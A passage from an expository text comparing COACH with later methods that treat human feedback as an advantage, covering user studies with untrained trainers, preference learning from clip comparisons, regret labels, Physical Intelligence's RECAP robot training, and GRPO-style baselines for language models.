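Bignold and colleagues suspect that many presses came too late and were applied to the next action. An untrained agent often changes its action from one step to the next, so a late "yes" is easily wrong, whereas a late "accelerate left" is usually still good advice. If they are right, the students may have judged the actions well enough, and an eligibility trace could recover some of the lost information. The agent in this study had no trace and added the ratings to its reward, so the experiment is evidence about the quality of the feedback but not about how well COACH would learn from it.

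The feedback was also scarce. Participants gave advice on about nine steps on average, and those who suggested actions gave advice more than twice as often as those who gave yes/no ratings. The yes/no group therefore averaged about six ratings or fewer per person, compared with the scripted teacher's 1,000 in Cart Pole. About 66 per cent of the ratings were positive.

A better interface might encourage trainers to give more feedback. In a 51-participant TAMER study that Knox co-wrote, people trained for longer and gave more feedback when the interface displayed the agent's uncertainty or its performance.

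### Untrained trainers

The largest recent studies of untrained trainers didn't use COACH. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) presents a platform for experiments with people and learning agents. In its study, 50 people trained agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze and play hide-and-seek, using a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. People who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests tended to train better agents, most clearly in the treasure task. In hide-and-seek, the human-trained agents did no better than agents that learned from programmed rewards alone.

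*GUIDE*, by the same laboratory, also used 50 untrained trainers and the same three games. Each person gave ten minutes of continuous ratings, which the algorithm added to the programmed reward. A network trained to imitate these ratings then supplied the ratings for another ten minutes. In the two maze games, the success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than with programmed rewards alone, and up to 40 points higher than with the adapted Deep TAMER.

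These results show that untrained people can give useful feedback in real time, but not whether reading it as an advantage would help. *GUIDE* treats ratings as rewards and builds its imitation network on the assumption that a rating depends only on the state and the action, although the paper notes that people's criteria often change during training. Both papers discuss COACH and Deep COACH, but neither includes experiments with them.

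Li, Hung and Whiteson tested TAMER with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, before Zhang and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest experiment so far on training agents in real time. Both the adults and the children in the museum study successfully trained agents to play a version of Super Mario. No comparable study exists for COACH. In its published TurtleBot and Minecraft experiments, the researchers did the training themselves. The closest may be the pilot study Wang mentions.

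No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent with COACH. In Beierling and colleagues' study, lay users taught a robot arm mainly by comparing movements, and the robot used a different learning algorithm. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines whether a robot's appearance affects people's bias towards praise, but it builds on TAMER.

Small studies are common in this field. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people trained robots and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robots. It lists ten of these as pilots with fewer than 25 participants. In the paper's own virtual-reality experiment, people's feedback better reflected how safe they felt near a robot when they chose when to give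 it than when the system asked for it. This favours COACH's usual interface, where people press a button whenever they have something to say, over the fixed schedule of Li and colleagues' scripted teacher.

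## Later methods that treat human judgements as advantages

An advantage is an action value with a baseline subtracted. In COACH, the trainer does this subtraction by judging each action against what the agent usually does. Deep COACH, E-COACH and CANDERE-COACH derive directly from the 2017 method and put the trainer's signal in the same place in the update. In CANDERE-COACH, Li and colleagues treat each +1 or −1 from the trainer as an estimate of the advantage. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) also cites the 2017 paper, but that alone doesn't show that its method derives from COACH.

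Other methods also treat human judgements as advantages, but they differ from COACH, and from each other, in who subtracts the baseline and which baseline they use.

### Choosing between two clips

Many algorithms now learn from comparisons instead of ratings. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm then looks for a function g that explains the choices, under the assumption that

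$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

where G is the sum of g over the steps of a clip. Most work assumes that g is the task reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that it is closer to the optimal advantage A\*. Their paper doesn't cite COACH.

In one of their examples, an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both lose 2 points, so the reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But each step away has an optimal advantage of −2, because the agent loses a point and then needs another step to get back. The clips' total advantages are therefore 0 and −4, so the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time. In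 earlier work, Knox and several of the same co-authors found that this model fitted a set of real human choices better than the reward model.

An algorithm can learn A\* without its programmer noticing. The two models share a formula, so an algorithm that fits it learns whichever quantity people were adding up, and the programmer may then train an agent to maximise that quantity as if it were a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the learned function is exactly A\*. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so whatever the discount factor, no policy can total more than 0, and an agent gets that total by always taking the best action.

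Small errors in the learned function can do more damage. Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step, because the constant cancels. In the example, a step away from the goal and back should total −2. If the learned function is 1.5 too high at every step, the round trip totals +1 and the agent can repeat it forever. If the function is too low, the agent ends the task as soon as it can, which is bad when the aim is to keep going. Knox and colleagues found in 1,080 simulated runs that whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total was highly predictive of which problem appeared. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, when there is nothing left to gain or lose, moved the learned function towards the right zero point. An agent that took the action with the highest learned value hardly needed these clips, since a constant doesn't change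 which action is highest.

The researchers generated all of these comparisons from A\*, so the experiments show what happens if people judge this way. The evidence that they do comes from the earlier work.

### Feedback that is never positive

In this account the person subtracts V\*, the value under the best possible policy. No action can have a higher value than that, so a trainer who rated single actions by this standard would never press "good".

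COACH can still learn from such a trainer, because criticising one action raises the preferences for the others. The table gives the changes for the early robot at the junction with λ = 0, in multiples of the step size.

| Action taken | Probability | Feedback | Change for straight | Change for detour | Change for door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.2 | −5 | +0.5 | −4 | +3.5 |
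| Door | 0.7 | −10 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| Average | | | +0.8 | +0.6 | −1.4 |

The early advantages of +8, +3 and −2 would produce exactly these averages, because the two kinds of feedback differ only by a baseline.

In most tasks, action values change with the policy, so the two kinds of feedback differ by more than a baseline. With λ = 0 and separate parameters for each state, A\* still favours the best action, because each state becomes a separate problem with fixed scores and the best action has the highest score. The exact average update eventually makes that action almost certain, provided that the robot keeps visiting the state.

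This stops holding when states share parameters. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 8 or a shortcut that ends at a corner. The shortcut is worth 10 if the robot turns the correct way at the corner and 0 if it doesn't. The correct turn is left on half the runs and right on the others, and the robot's camera doesn't show which. Whatever the robot does, it turns correctly half the time, so the shortcut is worth only 5 to it. A trainer who compares this robot with a perfect one gives the shortcut 0 and the safe route −2, and the robot learns to take the shortcut. The advantage under the current policy avoids this mistake. If the robot takes each route half the time, V is 6.5, so the shortcut gets −1.5 and the safe route +1.5.

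A long eligibility trace would also fix this. The trainer's criticism at the corner averages −5, and a trace that doesn't decay passes it back to the shortcut, which then looks worse than the safe route.

People give praise, as the trainers of the improving dog did, so A\*, which is never positive, can't fully describe their ratings. A comparison between two actions from the same state doesn't show which baseline the person had in mind, because subtracting either V\* or V from both action values leaves the same difference.

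### Recording which policy made the clip

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) turns the optimal-advantage account into a training method that needs no separate reward function. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness in behaviour, where A\* equals a constant times the logarithm of the best policy's probability for the action. The algorithm can therefore use the policy's log-probabilities in the comparison formula and adjust them to fit people's choices.

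This treats every clip as if an optimal agent had produced it. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this assumption causes errors when clips come from agents of different ability. An agent may do badly after a good move because it lacks skill, but the algorithm attributes the bad result to chance in the environment. They use *regret* only for the gap between V\* and the return that the agent that made the clip can expect after the action.

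Suppose the early robot also finds the dock in the side room only half the time, and otherwise ends its run with no further reward. The detour is then worth −4 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 to this robot, compared with 5 to a perfect one, and V at the junction falls to 1.1.

| Action | COACH: Q − V | Optimal advantage: Q\* − V\* | Negative regret: Q − V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | +8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | −0.6 | −5 | −9.5 |
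| Door | −1.1 | −10 | −10 |

(The definitions that Cho and colleagues use also include the bonus for randomness, which the table leaves out.)

Negative regret is 8.9 below COACH's advantage in every row, so it is the same signal with a different baseline. It meets MacGlashan and colleagues' condition that feedback should equal Q under the current policy minus a term that depends only on the state. The optimal advantage doesn't meet this condition, because it differs from COACH's advantage by 4.4 for the detour and by 8.9 for the other two.

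Using regret requires knowing which policy produced each clip, so Cho and colleagues store that policy as a label. Deep COACH, which replays old praise without reinterpreting it, could have used a similar label.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. In the hardest setting, which had few comparisons and used clips from policies that succeeded 20 or 50 per cent of the time, it beat Contrastive Preference Learning on all six. On a bin-picking task, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time and Contrastive Preference Learning 18 per cent. A method that first learned a reward function did better at opening a door (44 per cent against 34) and slightly better on two other tasks. A program that estimated regret made the comparisons, so the test favoured a method based on regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends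 the idea to language models and offers an explanation of how people can judge half-finished reasoning before they know the outcome.

### Robots that compute their own advantages

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has trained robot arms to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso with a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). In RECAP, the algorithm does the subtraction instead of the person. The policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written command into arm movements. After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until success, and it assigns a very low value to attempts that will fail.

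Suppose this network predicts that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 930. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer, so the advantage is +20. The algorithm labels the action with the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy network then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, its input always includes the positive label, so the network produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

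An expert can also take over the arms by remote control during an attempt and correct a mistake. RECAP labels these corrections positive whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable assuming experts always make good corrections, but they note that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to a humanoid robot for shops.

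RECAP resembles COACH only in using advantages, and its paper cites neither COACH nor TAMER. RECAP brings back the critic that COACH removed. The person demonstrates a better action instead of rating the robot's own, and can't mark one correction as more important than another. The signal also never multiplies a gradient. A negative label teaches the network to associate an action with that label, rather than pushing the policy away from the action.

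Adding a constant to every signal leaves the average update in COACH unchanged, but in RECAP it would change which actions count as positive. Amin and colleagues usually set RECAP's threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. They lowered the share to about 10 per cent for folding T-shirts, because training on demonstrations had produced a robot that was reliable but slow.

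Training on the robots' own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The method also worked without corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour on the T-shirt task by 50 per cent, and in another test the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up 97 per cent of the time. On the T-shirt task, RECAP also did far better than PPO, which multiplies gradients by advantages much as COACH does. But PPO had to learn from fixed data from earlier policies, which it isn't designed for.

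Unlike a full demonstration, a relative correction such as "further left" goes out of date once the robot has moved further left. D-COACH, the neural-network version of Corrective Advice, therefore keeps only a small store of recent corrections, as Li and colleagues explain in *From Action Labels to Sets*. A later version learns to predict which correction the trainer would give to the robot's current action.

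### Rating a complete answer

When a person rates a language model's complete answer, the whole answer can count as one action. The question is the state, and nothing comes afterwards, so Q is just the expected rating. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the REINFORCE gradient for this case:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\right]$$

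Here x is the question, y the answer and r its score. If the rater's signal is r, COACH's update is a sample of this gradient with no baseline subtracted. Several of COACH's difficulties disappear in this setting. Each rating comes with the answer it belongs to, so the algorithm doesn't have to guess a delay, and every answer is a first step, so the weight γ^t that COACH omits is always 1. If each word is treated as an action instead, the gradient for the answer is the sum of the gradients for its words, which is an eligibility trace with λ = 1 and a single rating at the end.

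*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) describes training of this kind, with one answer per question and a score of 1 or 0 used directly. A wrong answer then causes no update, just as the robot learned nothing from rolling out of the door when the weight was Q. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected score for the question as the baseline that minimises noise. This is exactly true if the gradients for all answers are the same size.

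A reply in a conversation can affect what the user writes next, but Knox and colleagues point out that the training of ChatGPT and several other models treated each reply as a one-step problem. This ignores the later turns if people's comparisons reveal a reward, but it is correct if they reveal the optimal advantage, A\*, which already includes the effect on later turns. The algorithm is the same either way, so we can't infer from its success which interpretation is right.

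Even a one-step problem can take a very long time to learn. Huang and colleagues construct one in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Under exact updates with separate parameters, the average score keeps rising while the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small, and training then stalls on a long plateau. Subtracting a baseline can't prevent this because it doesn't change the exact gradient. A COACH trainer who gave perfect advantages would therefore see the same collapse. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent it either. Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but repeatedly updating its reference point to the latest model.

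### Subtracting the average of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. The model answers the same question several times, typically 4 to 16. The algorithm scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score from it. In the standard form, given in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), it also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If every answer gets the same score, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if all the answers were wrong.

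A baseline is supposed to be independent of the answer it applies to. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that otherwise the gradient can become biased. A group's average includes the answer itself, but for a group of G answers a little algebra gives

$$r_i - \text{mean of all } G = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\bigl(r_i - \text{mean of the others}\bigr)$$

The overlap therefore only shrinks the update, by a quarter in a group of four. (Dividing by the standard deviation has a less tidy effect, and changes how much each question counts.)

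With this method, the rater doesn't have to know how good the model usually is. If a lenient rater adds 3 points to every answer in a group, the average also rises by 3 and the updates don't change. In COACH, such a bonus cancels only on average, and it makes individual updates noisier.

GRPO, like COACH, also reinforces mediocre actions while the agent still performs poorly. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, consider this a flaw. Suppose scores below zero mean failure, and four answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more likely, although it is wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues call the same behaviour policy shaping and consider it a strength.

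Which view is right depends on whether a slightly better score reflects real progress. A dog that stops walking on the grass has improved, even if its new route is too long, but a wrong proof that an unreliable grader marks −1 instead of −2 may be no closer to a right one. Garg and colleagues address unreliable graders by keeping the baseline from falling below a minimum score for a correct answer. With a minimum of 0, all four answers in the example would get negative advantages.

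While every group scores below the minimum, the baseline is constant, so the average update points the same way as it would without the minimum, apart from the effect of the standard-deviation step. The individual updates do change, because each now pushes the model away from a wrong answer and none pushes it towards the least bad one. Garg and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to grade solutions to coding or maths problems. With the minimum in place, the model trained on code did better at maths than its GRPO counterpart, and the one trained on maths did better at code.

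A group baseline needs several actions from the same state. A language model can easily answer one question 16 times, but a robot would have to return to exactly the same position before each try. A robot learning in someone's flat therefore needs a baseline from a learned value function, as in RECAP, or from a trainer who remembers how the robot usually behaves.
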